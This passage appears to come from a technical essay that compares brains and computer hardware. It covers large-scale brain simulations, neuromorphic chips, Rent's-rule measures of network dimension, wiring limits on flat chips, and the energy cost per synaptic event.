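Three GPUs could do the arithmetic, but storing the synapses would take thousands. Even at 100 FLOP per spike, the top of Carlsmith's range, the arithmetic would need fewer than 300 GPUs. This calculation leaves out communication between GPUs, which becomes another bottleneck once a model is spread over thousands of them.

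In their 2025 report on brain emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain would need about 20 GPUs and a human one about 20,000. The human figure is close to what storage alone would suggest. These figures are for copying a brain synapse by synapse, and a program that did a brain's work in some other way might need far less memory.

### A model with 86 billion neurons

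A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the network, which has 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses spread over 14,012 GPUs. Its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a type of point neuron whose voltage leaks away between inputs.

No one has mapped the connections of a human brain, so the team had to generate most of them. It divided the brain into cubes three millimetres across and used ordinary MRI scans to set the number of neurons in each. It used diffusion imaging, which traces bundles of nerve fibres by the movement of water along them, to set the probability that neurons in one cube connect to neurons in another. The program then drew individual connections at random according to those probabilities. Inside each cube of cortex, it followed a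 published template for a small cortical circuit. The team also assumed that all long-range connections are excitatory.

The number of synapses was also a choice, which Lu and colleagues say users can make "according to the computing budget". The model averages 556 per neuron, about a tenth of the number in a real brain. The paper describes settings of 1,000 inputs for each neuron in the cortex and 100 for each in the cerebellum. Those settings can't account for the whole total, because the paper also states that four-fifths of the neurons are in the cerebellum, which would give an average of about 280.

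The often-quoted figure of 120 times slower than real time applies only to the busiest of the simulation's three runs. The last column below gives the model's equivalent of TEPS, which is the number of synapses times the firing rate, divided by the running time.

| Average firing rate | Time to simulate one second | Spikes through synapses per second of running time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per second | 65 seconds | 5.1 × 10¹² |
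| 15 per second | 78.8 seconds | 9.1 × 10¹² |
| 30 per second | 118.8 seconds | 1.2 × 10¹³ |

The best of these rates is about one thirty-fourth of the Graph 500 record, although the Fudan team used more GPUs. The chips and software also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the task. Still, the gap suggests that a TEPS score doesn't measure how fast a machine could simulate a brain.

The firing rate more than quadruples between the runs with the lowest and highest rates, but the running time less than doubles. A straight line through those two runs suggests that the computation would still take about 49 seconds if no neuron fired. Real neurons probably average less than one spike per second, so at a realistic rate the model would still run around 50 times slower than real time. Most of the running time is spent on work that must be done at every step, whether or not there are spikes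 to deliver.

Lu and colleagues blame memory access and communication rather than arithmetic. The brain's uneven wiring is part of the trouble. Some cubes send out 35 times as many connections as others, and all the GPUs must wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. According to *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), an earlier account of the same model, memory size determines how many neurons a GPU can hold. The fullest GPUs held 61.3 million, ten times the average.

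The team got its speed largely by managing how GPUs communicate. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, a commentary from Sandia National Laboratories, explain that GPUs within a group exchange spikes directly, while a bridge forwards messages to other groups. This greatly reduces the number of routes in use at once. The program also sends, computes and receives at the same time where it can, so a GPU processes local spikes while waiting for distant ones.

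Lu and colleagues report that, during a visual task, the model's activity had a correlation above 0.65 with that of the human brain it represents. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team had adjusted the model to fit brain scans. Wang and Aimone think the work is an important step, but say such experiments can only "paint the brain in broad strokes".

### Neurons traded for synapses

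Lu and colleagues also list earlier large simulations, several of which ran on the K computer, Fugaku's predecessor. The largest appear below with the Fudan model.

| Model and machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Times slower than life | Basis of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 5,970 | 2,482 | – |
| Cortex, K computer | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 4,060 | 322 | distance between neurons |
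| TrueNorth network, Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 250 | 388 | macaque brain |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | – | – | 416 | known anatomy |
| Fudan model, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 556 | 65 to 119 | brain scans |

The two models with a realistic number of synapses per neuron have the fewest neurons. Between the first row and the last, the number of neurons grows 46-fold, but the number of synapses grows only about fourfold. "Human-scale" in this field usually refers to the number of neurons, which need little memory compared with synapses.

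A third trade-off is how much detail to include in each cell. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* reports that in 2025 Kuriyama and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The model has nearly 10,000 times fewer neurons than the Fudan model. But each neuron has about 2,900 synapses, and Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes cells modelled down to their individual branches. The model can therefore include at least some of the processing in dendrites that a point neuron leaves out. The Allen Institute presents it as a way to study how seizures spread or what goes wrong in a disease, where realistic cell behaviour matters more than the number of neurons.

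Wang and Aimone expect this kind of detail to become the harder problem. The Fudan run used roughly a tenth of the FLOP/s of an exascale machine (one that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second) to simulate roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses. They infer from this that today's largest supercomputers are roughly capable of running a model with every synapse, though its neurons would be simple and identical, it would learn nothing, and it would run much slower than real time. Memory is the bottleneck for such point neurons. Adding learning and dendrites would increase the computation by an amount they can only guess at, and neurons could eventually need more of it than synapses, so memory may not be the bottleneck for realistic neurons.

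Speed matters more when a model learns, because some changes in the brain's wiring take months, while spikes take milliseconds. A simulation running 65 times slower than real time needs more than two months to simulate a day, and would need centuries to simulate a childhood. Wang and Aimone would ideally like simulations to run much faster than a brain.

### Neuromorphic machines and the fly brain

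Neuromorphic chips address the memory problem by storing neurons and synapses in the cores that process them. Each core does most of its work only when a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, joins 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can hold up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. In 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester with a million small processor cores, can simulate up to about a billion neurons.

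Intel has compared Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex. But Hala Point has room for only about 110 synapses per neuron, and Darwin Monkey for about 50, while neurons in the human brain have thousands. If every neuron needed 6,000 synapses, Hala Point's 128 billion would be enough for only about 21 million neurons.

In 2025, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories loaded the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto Loihi 2 chips. It took twelve chips, although one should have been enough going by Hala Point's totals, which work out to about a million neurons and 110 million synapses per chip.

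This is because the totals assume that connections are spread evenly. Each core has a fixed amount of memory for its neurons' incoming and outgoing connections. Some neurons in a fly's brain have far more partners than others, so a core can run out of memory when it holds very few neurons. The researchers had to find more compact ways to store and route the connections, and to spread the neurons thinly. On twelve chips, each core holds about a hundred neurons, while the hardware allows up to 8,192.

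Once in place, the model ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations of the same network on conventional hardware. Its advantage grew as fewer neurons fired, which is the opposite of the Fudan model's difficulty. A silent synapse on Loihi 2 requires almost no work, whereas a GPU simulation still has to compute every step. Most neurons in a living brain are silent at any given moment, so a brain simulation would spend most of its time in this condition. Running the simulation faster doesn't establish whether the simulated fly brain also predicts what a fly does.

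## Network dimension and the wiring rule brains share with circuits

Counts of neurons and synapses do not show which elements connect to which. Two networks with the same numbers of elements and connections can differ in how many of those connections join neighbours and how many run from end to end. Neuroscientists have measured this difference in nervous systems using a standard method from circuit engineering, and found values close to those of computer circuits. This is the best-known evidence that brains and chips share a pattern of wiring.

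### Rent's rule

The measure comes from Rent's rule. Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2017), in *A method for validating Rent’s rule for technological and biological networks*, trace it to two internal IBM memos that Rent wrote in 1960 and that Landman and Russo made known in 1971. Draw a boundary around a block of a circuit, then count the logic gates inside and the connections that cross the boundary. Across blocks of many sizes, the two numbers roughly follow

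$$C = k \times n^{p}$$

where $C$ is the number of crossing connections, $n$ is the number of gates in the block, $k$ is the average number of connections per gate, and $p$ is the Rent exponent.

Suppose each gate has four connections. If $p$ is 0.5, a block of 100 gates has 40 connections to the outside, and a block of 10,000 gates has 400. If $p$ is 0.75, the same blocks have about 126 and 4,000. The exponent sets how quickly outside connections increase with the number of gates, from no increase when $p$ is 0 to a proportional increase when $p$ is 1.

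The rule is an observed regularity with much scatter, and no theory predicts it. It also overestimates the connections of the largest blocks, because little of the circuit is left outside them to connect to, so researchers usually leave those blocks out.

### From an exponent to a dimension

The exponent has a geometric meaning, which is easiest to see in a grid where every node connects only to its nearest neighbours. On a flat grid, a square block with sides of $s$ nodes contains $s^2$ nodes, and about $4s$ connections cross its edge. The crossing connections therefore grow as $n^{1/2}$. In a three-dimensional grid, a cube contains $s^3$ nodes and about $6s^2$ connections cross its faces, so they grow as $n^{2/3}$. For a grid with $D$ dimensions,

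$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{D} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad D = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

The second formula also gives the topological dimension of a network that isn't a grid. An exponent of 0.75 gives a dimension of 4, which means outside connections grow as fast as they would in a four-dimensional grid. The network still sits in ordinary space, but it has more long connections than a grid would have there.

To find the exponent, a program splits the network into two halves of about equal size, choosing the split that cuts as few connections as it can manage. It then splits each half in the same way, and so on. At each stage it records the average number of nodes in a piece and the average number of connections that leave it. Suppose pieces of 16 nodes have 40 outside connections on average and pieces of 256 nodes have 320. Then

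$$p = \frac{\log(320/40)}{\log(256/16)} = 0.75$$

This procedure ignores where the nodes are, so it works on any list of connections.

### A circuit, a worm and two human networks

In *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010) applied the procedure to four networks. One was a standard test circuit of 440 logic gates. Another was the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 277 neurons, linked where a synapse joins them. The other two were human brain networks. The first had 104 brain regions, linked if their volumes were correlated across 259 people. The second had 1,000 regions of cortex, with links estimated from diffusion scans of five people.

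| Network | Dimensions of the space | Rent exponent | Topological dimension | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit, 440 gates | 2 | 0.73 | 3.8 | 3.2 to 4.5 |
| Worm, 277 neurons | 3 | 0.77 | 4.4 | 2.9 to 6.0 |
| Human brain, 104 regions | 3 | 0.75 | 4.1 | 2.6 to 5.7 |
| Human brain, 1,000 regions | 3 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 2.4 to 6.7 |

Each network's estimated dimension is higher than that of the space it occupies. The gap is clear for the circuit but less certain for the three nervous systems, because the intervals for their dimensions all include 3. However, the intervals for their exponents stay just above two-thirds, the value for a three-dimensional grid.

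The choice of method adds more uncertainty. Alcalde Cuesta and his co-authors got an exponent of 0.67 for the worm (dimension 3) by repeatedly halving the network, and up to 0.92 (dimension 12) by covering it with boxes of increasing size. The box method works poorly on the worm because every neuron is only a few steps from every other, so one box soon covers the whole network. The two teams that used the same halving software also got different exponents, 0.67 and 0.77.

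The nodes also differ. A gate performs one logical operation, while each of the 1,000 cortical regions contains about 16 million neurons. The links range from metal wires to synapses to correlations between volumes, and Bassett and colleagues call the inference from those correlations to nerve fibres somewhat conjectural. The similar exponents describe how the parts of each network connect at one chosen scale. They don't show that a gate is equivalent to a neuron, or that either is equivalent to a brain region.

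### Efficient wiring that could be shorter

A network with a dimension above 3 can't have only short connections. To see how much extra length the actual networks have, the team reconnected the nodes in two ways, keeping each node's position and the number of connections the same. One version used the shortest connections that still joined all the nodes, and the other placed connections at random.

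| Network | Actual dimension | Shortest connections | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 3.8 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Worm | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Human brain, 104 regions | 4.1 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Human brain, 1,000 regions | 4.5 | 2.3 | 7.1 |

In the 1,000-region network, the average connection was less than half as long with the shortest wiring as in the actual brain, and more than twice as long with random wiring.

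Bassett and colleagues call such wiring cost-efficient but not minimal, where "efficient" refers to the layout. They placed 5,000 boxes of random sizes on each network and counted the nodes inside each box and the connections crossing its sides. This gave them a second Rent exponent, for physical space. In theory, the best possible layout of these networks would make the spatial exponent equal to the topological one. The spatial and topological exponents were 0.74 and 0.77 in the worm, and both were 0.78 in the 1,000-region brain. They were further apart in the 104-region brain, at 0.83 and 0.75.

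The circuit was the least efficient of the four, at 0.90 and 0.73. However, the team had no manufactured chip to measure. It arranged the gates with a search program and acknowledges that the layout was not the best possible, so we can learn little about real chips from this part of the comparison.

Bassett and colleagues think the extra wiring evolved because a high-dimensional network can do more. Their measurements suggest that evolution favoured something besides short wiring, but don't show what. The other benefit could be, for example, faster communication between distant regions or resistance to damage.

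### White matter and grey matter

The same study used the exponent to make a prediction about other mammals. Grey matter contains the brain's cell bodies and most of its synapses, and white matter is largely long axons. Larger brains have proportionally more white matter. Two older surveys found that white matter volume $W$ grows as grey matter volume $G$ to the power of 1.22 or 1.24.

Rent's rule offers an explanation. Treat the number of processing elements as proportional to $G$. If the white matter is roughly a sphere, the number of axons that can pass through it is proportional to its cross-section, which grows as $W^{2/3}$. Putting both into the rule gives

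$$W^{2/3} \propto G^{p} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad W \propto G^{3p/2}$$

The spatial exponent of 0.83 from the 104-region human network gives a predicted power of 1.24, so a mammal with ten times as much grey matter should have about 17 times as much white matter. The 1,000-region network gives 1.17, which is a little low, perhaps because diffusion scans tend to miss long connections.

This is the most impressive result in the paper, because the human scans and the animal volumes are independent data. It is weaker evidence for Rent's rule in particular, since earlier models had predicted a power of about 1.33 from different assumptions. The "processing elements" also can't be neurons, because the derivation needs a fixed number of them per cubic millimetre of grey matter, and in most mammals neurons become sparser as the brain gets bigger.

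### Dimension and computing ability

To support the argument that a higher dimension brings more computing ability, Bassett and colleagues point out that high-performance processors have higher Rent exponents than simple memory chips. They add that white and grey matter volumes imply a higher exponent for the cortex than for the cerebellum. This fits the common view that the cortex does more complex processing, though they say this needs direct study.

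The main problem for this argument is that random wiring raised the dimension in all four cases. For any one network the difference is within the margin of error, but Alcalde Cuesta's team also found that randomizing usually raised the exponent in a set of nine networks, five of them circuits. One of their methods was degree-preserving rewiring, which shuffles connections but keeps the number at each node the same. In a large random network, nearly every connection from a small block leads outside it, so the number of outside connections grows in proportion to the block's size. The exponent then approaches 1 and the dimension has no upper limit, even though a processor with its wires reconnected at random would not work.

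A high exponent may accompany high performance in working circuits because engineers use long wires only when a job needs them. Adding long wires doesn't by itself make a circuit more capable.

Networks that don't compute can also have high exponents. Using repeated halving, Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues found an exponent of 0.73 for the power grid of the western United States and 0.76 for a map of protein interactions in yeast, compared with 0.72 for the test circuit that Bassett's team used and 0.67 for the worm.

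The spatial form of the rule holds for an even wider range of networks. Papadopoulos, Blinder and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding of biological distribution networks with differing environmental constraints*, found it in the blood vessels on the surface of rat and mouse brains and in three species of fungus, with exponents of 0.51 to 0.59. A model that only minimised the power lost in moving fluid under a changing load gave an exponent of 0.55. *Network architecture of energy landscapes in mesoscopic quantum systems* (2018) adds the London Underground. The topological form distinguishes nervous systems from vessels and fungi, but not from power grids. The vessels and fungi have topological exponents of 0.1 to 0.35, which correspond to dimensions of about 1.1 to 1.5, less than the two dimensions they spread across.

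Designers can also choose the exponent. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) describes a plan for brain-like hardware in which each neuron receives about 17 connections from its own neighbourhood, 18 from the surrounding region and 18 from further away. These connections give an exponent of 0.99 and, according to the paper, a practically infinite dimension.

Because a GPU keeps a network's connections in memory, the exponent of the chip's wiring doesn't limit the exponent of the network. In the fully connected network of 1,000 units described earlier, a block of 10 units has 19,800 connections to or from the rest, and a block of 100 has 180,000. That is about nine times as many connections for ten times as many units, so the exponent over this range is about 0.96 and the dimension is about 24. A high dimension requires extra wiring only if designers build every connection as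 a wire.

### The fly brain at the level of neurons

Maps of the fruit fly's brain let researchers test Rent's rule on neurons instead of large regions. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* describes a map of more than 25,000 neurons and includes a Rent analysis. The researchers treated the brain's anatomical compartments as blocks. For each compartment, they measured computation by counting the sites where neurons release chemical signals, and outside connections by counting the neurons with synapses both inside and outside the compartment.

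Almost all the compartments had exponents in the range of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 found in human-designed systems that pack their parts as tightly as possible. One compartment, the ellipsoid body, was just outside this range, perhaps because its neurons connect so densely to one another.

These values are lower than the 0.75 or so for worms and humans, but they aren't directly comparable because the two studies counted different things. Bassett and colleagues counted every connection that crossed a boundary, while the fly researchers counted each neuron once, however many synapses it had on the other side. *Network-driven design principles for neuromorphic systems* recommends a similar count for neural networks, because a single incoming line can branch inside a block. The choice matters little for logic gates but a great deal for neurons, which have far more partners.

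The same fly study shows that two networks can differ greatly even when both are of a kind that follows Rent's rule. It compared the fly's neurons with a standard test circuit that has about as many nodes. Three-quarters of neuron pairs are linked by a path with fewer than three neurons between them, even when only connections of at least five synapses are counted. In the circuit, a typical pair of gates has 60 other gates between them.

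Ódor, Papp and Deco (2025), in *Fluctuation-dissipation of the Kuramoto model on fruit-fly connectomes*, estimated the fly brain's dimension by counting how many neurons lie within one step of a given neuron, within two steps, and so on. In a grid with $D$ dimensions, this count grows as the number of steps to the power of $D$. They got about 6 for a full fly brain and 5 for the partial map, but they call these estimates rather uncertain because they could use only the first three steps before they began to run out of neurons to count. A different definition, based on how a random walk spreads through a network, gave the same full brain a dimension of only 2.1.

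*Synchronization transitions on connectome graphs with external force* (2023) gives a network dimension of 5.4 for the partial fly map and 3 to 4 for human networks. The human networks come from scans that can't resolve single neurons, so part of the difference may be due to the maps' different levels of detail.

Economy of wiring best fits these findings. *Evolution of Brains and Computers* treats the shared rule as convergent design, in which limits on wiring led evolution and engineers to similar arrangements. Fly researchers reach a similar conclusion about packing, and note that the rule holds almost regardless of what a system computes. Such arrangements may not require much optimisation. Péntek and Ercsey-Ravasz (2025), in *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, reproduced many features of the wiring between regions of the fly brain from little more than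 the fact that long axons are rarer than short ones. They did not test Rent's rule, but their result is a reason to be careful about inferring purpose from large-scale patterns.

### The "eleven-dimensional" brain

The press release *Blue Brain Team Discovers a Multi-Dimensional Universe in Brain Networks* (2017) announced structures in the brain with "up to eleven dimensions". Discover magazine collected headlines, including one claiming that the brain sees the world as an eleven-dimensional multiverse, and called them completely misleading.

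The research behind them, *Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* by Reimann, Nolte and colleagues (2017), uses "dimension" in a sense unrelated to Rent exponents. The team looked for cliques, groups of neurons in which every neuron connects to every other. Two connected points make a line, which has one dimension, three make a triangle, which has two, and four make a pyramid, which has three. Five points that are all equally far apart don't fit into ordinary space, so mathematicians assign them a fourth dimension. A clique of $n + 1$ neurons is called an $n$-dimensional simplex. An eleven-dimensional structure is therefore twelve neurons with a connection between every pair, and those neurons occupy the same three-dimensional tissue as any others.

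The team counted only directed simplices, in which the neurons can form a sequence where each one sends a connection to all those after it. They searched a computer model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 8 million connections. It consistently contained simplices of up to six or seven dimensions, which means seven or eight neurons, and as many as 80 million with three dimensions. In a random network of that size, where any neuron connects to any other with a probability of 0.8%, the expected number of three-dimensional simplices is only about

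$$31{,}000^4 \times 0.008^6 \approx 240{,}000$$

because each needs four neurons in a particular order and six connections.

The researchers also tried two more realistic controls. One kept the shapes of the model's neurons but connected them by a random rule. The other kept the average chance of a connection between each pair of cell types at each distance. Both had far fewer simplices than the original model, and the gap widened as the dimension rose.

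The findings also hold in real tissue. In 55 experiments on slices of rat cortex, recording from up to 12 neurons at once, Reimann and colleagues found many simplices with up to three dimensions and one with four. *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome* (Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues, 2024) used an electron-microscope map of mouse cortex. A central part of the map, with 14,559 neurons and about 820,000 connections, contained seven-dimensional simplices. A random network with the same number of neurons would need about 13.7 million connections to be likely to contain one.

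Cortical wiring is therefore much more clustered than expected by chance, and the clusters seem to affect activity. In the 2017 simulations, neurons tended to fire together more if they belonged to larger simplices, and mouse recordings showed the same tendency. Firing together may make signals more reliable, but it also means that the neurons carry less independent information. *Heterogeneous and higher-order cortical connectivity undergirds efficient, robust, and reliable neural codes* links simplices to activity that varies along fewer dimensions.

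The dimension of a network's largest simplex does not indicate its computing power. The fly's ellipsoid body contains a group of 25 neurons in which every cell connects to every other in both directions, forming a 24-dimensional simplex. A fully connected artificial network of 1,000 units contains a 999-dimensional simplex, even if its weights are random.

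## Whether flat chips can carry three-dimensional wiring, and at what energy cost

A GPU can store a network of any dimension in its memory, but signals still have to travel between the parts that store and process data, and the machine's shape limits how many wires can connect those parts. A brain is three-dimensional, so it can fit many more wires through its middle than a nearly flat chip with the same number of parts. This is the most serious argument that the difference in wiring limits what chips can do.

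### Counting the wires across the middle

The computer scientist Clark Thompson worked out the geometry of wiring on a flat chip in the late 1970s. *VLSI Theory and Parallel Supercomputing* (Leiserson, 1989) describes his model, in which each element of a circuit occupies a square on a grid and each wire follows the grid lines. Wires may cross, and a circuit is measured by the area it covers.

A network's bisection width is the smallest number of connections whose removal splits it into two halves. It is 1 for a branching tree, $\sqrt{n}$ for a square grid of $n$ nodes, and $n/2$ for a hypercube, a densely linked network once common in parallel computers. Thompson proved that a network with bisection width $w$ needs an area of at least about $w^2$. Roughly, a square $w$ grid points on a side has room for only about $w$ wires across its middle, so a network that needs more wires there needs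 a bigger square.

Now pack $N$ elements as tightly as possible. In a square, about $N^{1/2}$ wires can cross the middle. In a cube, the middle is a surface instead of a line, and about $N^{2/3}$ wires can cross it. For 86 billion elements, the number of neurons in a human brain,

$$N^{1/2} \approx 290{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad N^{2/3} \approx 19{,}500{,}000$$

The cube has room for $N^{1/6}$, or about 66, times as many wires. To fit that many, a flat layout would need sides 66 times as long, and so 4,400 times the area. Real chips have several layers of wiring, which increases their capacity by a fixed factor, but the gap still widens as $N$ grows. Better transistors cannot close the gap because it comes from geometry.

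However, this argument is based only on the number of wires, and wires differ in how much they can carry. A machine's bisection bandwidth is the smallest traffic capacity across any cut that divides it into equal halves. It equals the number of wires crossing that cut multiplied by the signals each can carry per second, so one fast wire can replace many slow ones.

### Fat-trees

A general-purpose machine also has to run networks whose wiring differs from its own. Leiserson showed that one design, the fat-tree, can run any network of about its own size. Its processors are the leaves of a branching tree, and switches at the branch points pass messages up and down. The connections get thicker towards the trunk, with more wires in each. In a flat fat-tree, a branch with $m$ processors has about $\sqrt{m}$ wires to the rest of the machine, which is as many as could cross the edge of a flat region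 containing $m$ processors.

To imitate another network laid out in a square, the fat-tree assigns one processor to each location in the square and replaces each wire with a message. Any region of area $m$ in the original has at most about $\sqrt{m}$ wires leaving it, and the matching branch of the fat-tree has about the same number, so no branch receives much more traffic than it can handle. The delay before all the messages arrive is polylogarithmic, meaning that it grows only as a power of the logarithm of $n$. For 86 billion processors, the logarithm to base 2 is about 36 and its square is about 1,300.

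The same result holds in three dimensions if the branches thicken faster, in proportion to $m^{2/3}$. Greenberg and Leiserson (1986), in *Randomized Routing on Fat-Trees*, proved that a fat-tree can efficiently simulate any routing network of comparable physical volume. Their method sends messages at random times and resends any that are blocked. A machine can therefore run a network wired like a brain without copying the brain's physical wiring.

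These theorems only compare machines with the same number of dimensions, flat or solid, so they don't remove the 66-fold difference between a square and a cube. But a machine large enough to hold a brain's synapses would have to be a data centre, which is three-dimensional even though each chip is flat. Data centres stack their chips in racks and join them with cables that run in all three directions.

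Some of the difficulty returns at larger scales because, as Leiserson notes, chips, boards and cabinets all have many more components inside than connections to the outside. Designers can reduce the traffic between these units by placing parts that communicate often close together, as Lu and colleagues did when they divided their simulated brain among GPUs. Greenfield (2010), in *Communication Locality in Computation*, found that programs vary greatly in how much they benefit. On a simulated 32-core chip, some programs sent most of their messages to nearby cores, while one sent them almost evenly across the chip. Brains are among the easier cases because most of their connections are short.

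### Three proposed barriers

*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), a preprint, turns the geometric argument into three "scaling barriers" that are supposed to prevent conventional chips from emulating a brain. The barriers are in communication, memory bandwidth and energy, and the preprint quantifies each one.

For communication, the preprint derives an overhead of $N^{1/6} \times F$ extra data movements per time step, where $F$ is the number of connections per neuron. With 86 billion neurons and 7,000 connections each, it calculates

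$$660 \times 7{,}000 \approx 4.6 \text{ million}$$

The sixth root of 86 billion is 66, not 660, so the product should be about 460,000. The abstract also gives a different formula, $N^{2/3} \times F$.

A bigger problem is that the factor of 7,000, $F$, cancels when we compare flat and three-dimensional computers, which leaves the original factor of 66. An axon that crosses the middle of the brain carries one spike across and then branches to its many targets on the other side. A computer can likewise send one message and look up the targets after it arrives. Even if a flat computer sent a separate message to every target, a three-dimensional computer working the same way would send just as many.

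The preprint's proposition gives this number as the extra movements for the whole network, but its worked example uses it as the number for each neuron. Multiplying by ten billion firing neurons gives 4.6 × 10¹⁶ movements per second, far above the preprint's figure of 10¹² for a GPU. With the whole-network count and an assumed 1,000 time steps per second, the corrected overhead is only 4.6 × 10⁸ movements per second, even with $F$ left in.

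The bandwidth calculation is sounder. It assumes one spike per neuron per second and 8 bytes of memory traffic for each synapse that a spike reaches:

$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 7{,}000 \times 8 \approx 4.8 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes per second}$$

That is about 1,400 times the memory bandwidth of one H100, the older NVIDIA GPU. But one H100 couldn't hold the network. At 4 bytes per weight, the synapses would fill the memory of about 30,000 H100s, which together have 21 times the bandwidth required. The preprint rightly adds that spikes update scattered memory locations, which limits GPUs to 1% to 10% of their peak bandwidth. The 30,000 GPUs would then have twice the required bandwidth at 10%, but only a fifth of it at 1%. Bandwidth could therefore still slow an emulation down, but by far less than a factor of 1,400. The preprint's forecast that bandwidth will take decades to catch up applies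 only to running a whole brain on one chip.

The preprint's energy calculation uses 60 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation, which comes from dividing an H100's power of about 700 watts by 10¹³ operations per second. NVIDIA specifies about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit matrix arithmetic on that chip, which lowers the figure to about 0.7 pJ. A Rubin uses about 0.6 pJ per 16-bit FLOP, including data centre overheads. At 0.7 pJ, the arithmetic for 10¹⁴ operations per second takes 70 watts, compared with 6 kilowatts in the preprint.

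The preprint's estimate for memory is more credible. Fetching a 64-bit word from memory outside the processor takes about 640 pJ, so 10¹⁴ fetches per second would use 64 kilowatts, however efficient the arithmetic is. The abstract's figure of 6 megawatts for the whole system is also plausible, because 30,000 H100s at full power would draw 21 megawatts, which is a simpler reason than the one in the preprint.

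A GPU emulation that copies every synapse would therefore need tens of thousands of chips and megawatts of power. *The Dimensionality Gap* acknowledges that 10,000 to 1,000,000 GPUs could overcome all three barriers, but calls a cluster of that size impractical. NVIDIA's specification for a data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs suggests that the lower part of this range is achievable with ordinary engineering. The preprint also says that AI may not need brain-like hardware, because language models already do impressive things on GPUs without brain-like connectivity. Its full title refers to barriers to artificial general intelligence, but its argument covers only one possible route, emulating a brain on GPUs.

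### The corpus callosum as a data link

The corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the two halves of the cortex, provides a real cut on which to test the geometric argument. It is usually estimated to contain about 200 million axons, ten times the 19.5 million wires that $N^{2/3}$ gives for a brain-sized cube. The numbers differ because the formula describes how capacity grows and isn't meant to count fibres. The cut doesn't perfectly bisect the brain, since some signals between the two sides take other routes, but the corpus callosum is the main link between the hemispheres.

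To send the callosum's traffic over a wire, a computer has to report which axon fired and when. It takes 28 bits to identify one axon among 200 million, and another 4 bits can give a rough time, which makes 4 bytes per spike. If each axon fires once per second, the traffic is

$$2 \times 10^{8} \times 1 \times 4 = 8 \times 10^{8} \text{ bytes per second}$$

or 6.4 gigabits per second. Signal Integrity Journal's *How Interconnects Work* describes a single link between chips on a circuit board that carries 50 gigabits per second and uses about a quarter of a watt. One such link could carry the callosum's traffic almost eight times over. At ten spikes per second, the traffic would need two links.

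A cruder method would send no addresses, just one bit for every axon every millisecond, whether or not the axon had fired. This would require 200 gigabits per second, which four links could carry using one watt, and it would work at any firing rate up to a thousand spikes per second.

A few wires can replace 200 million axons because electronic signals are so much faster. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of brains and computers, Cannell puts silicon's advantage at about a millionfold in both signals per second and signal speed. Signals travel at up to 100 metres per second along the fastest axons and at roughly half the speed of light along wires. A signal in the brain can travel about 10 centimetres in the time of one spike, while a signal in a data centre could cross 100 metres in less than a thousandth of that time.

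Silicon's millionfold speed advantage more than makes up for the 66-fold shortage of wires in a flat machine, but time-multiplexing already uses much of that advantage.

A real emulation would have to split the network among thousands of chips, so one cut through the middle is a lenient test. A much harsher test is to assume that every chip must receive every spike in the brain. At 0.7 spikes per second each, 86 billion neurons produce about 6 × 10¹⁰ spikes per second. With 5 bytes per spike, every chip would have to receive 2.4 terabits per second, which would take 48 of the 50-gigabit links and about 12 watts. The switches that copied and forwarded the messages would use more power, but the wires could carry the traffic. Delay is harder to deal with, and was a large part of why the Fudan simulation ran so far behind real time.

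### Energy per synaptic event

The brain uses 20 watts, and spikes pass through its synapses 3.6 × 10¹⁴ times per second, which works out to 0.056 pJ each time. Olin-Ammentorp uses a wider range of synapse counts and gets 0.03 to 0.3 pJ. Both calculations attribute all of the brain's energy use to its synapses, including the upkeep of its cells.

Measurements of the chemistry give a lower figure for signalling alone. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP, and *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) puts the energy from one molecule at 9.78 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. According to *Robust and efficient enriched representation with intrinsic neuronal heterogeneity* (2024), a neuron uses about 120 million ATP molecules per spike. That is 12 pJ, or 0.002 pJ for each of 6,000 synapses. When a synapse releases a packet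 of transmitter, the receiving cell uses about 140,000 more ATP molecules, or 0.014 pJ. The two amounts per synapse add up to 0.016 pJ, less than a third of the 0.056 pJ average.

*Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) divides the cortex's energy use between computation and communication. It counts spikes travelling along axons as communication, and finds that long-distance communication uses more than 20 times as much energy as computation. A later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, lowers computation to 0.1 watts and puts long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, a ratio of 35. The ratio depends heavily on how the papers separate computation from communication, but both put communication at about 4 watts.

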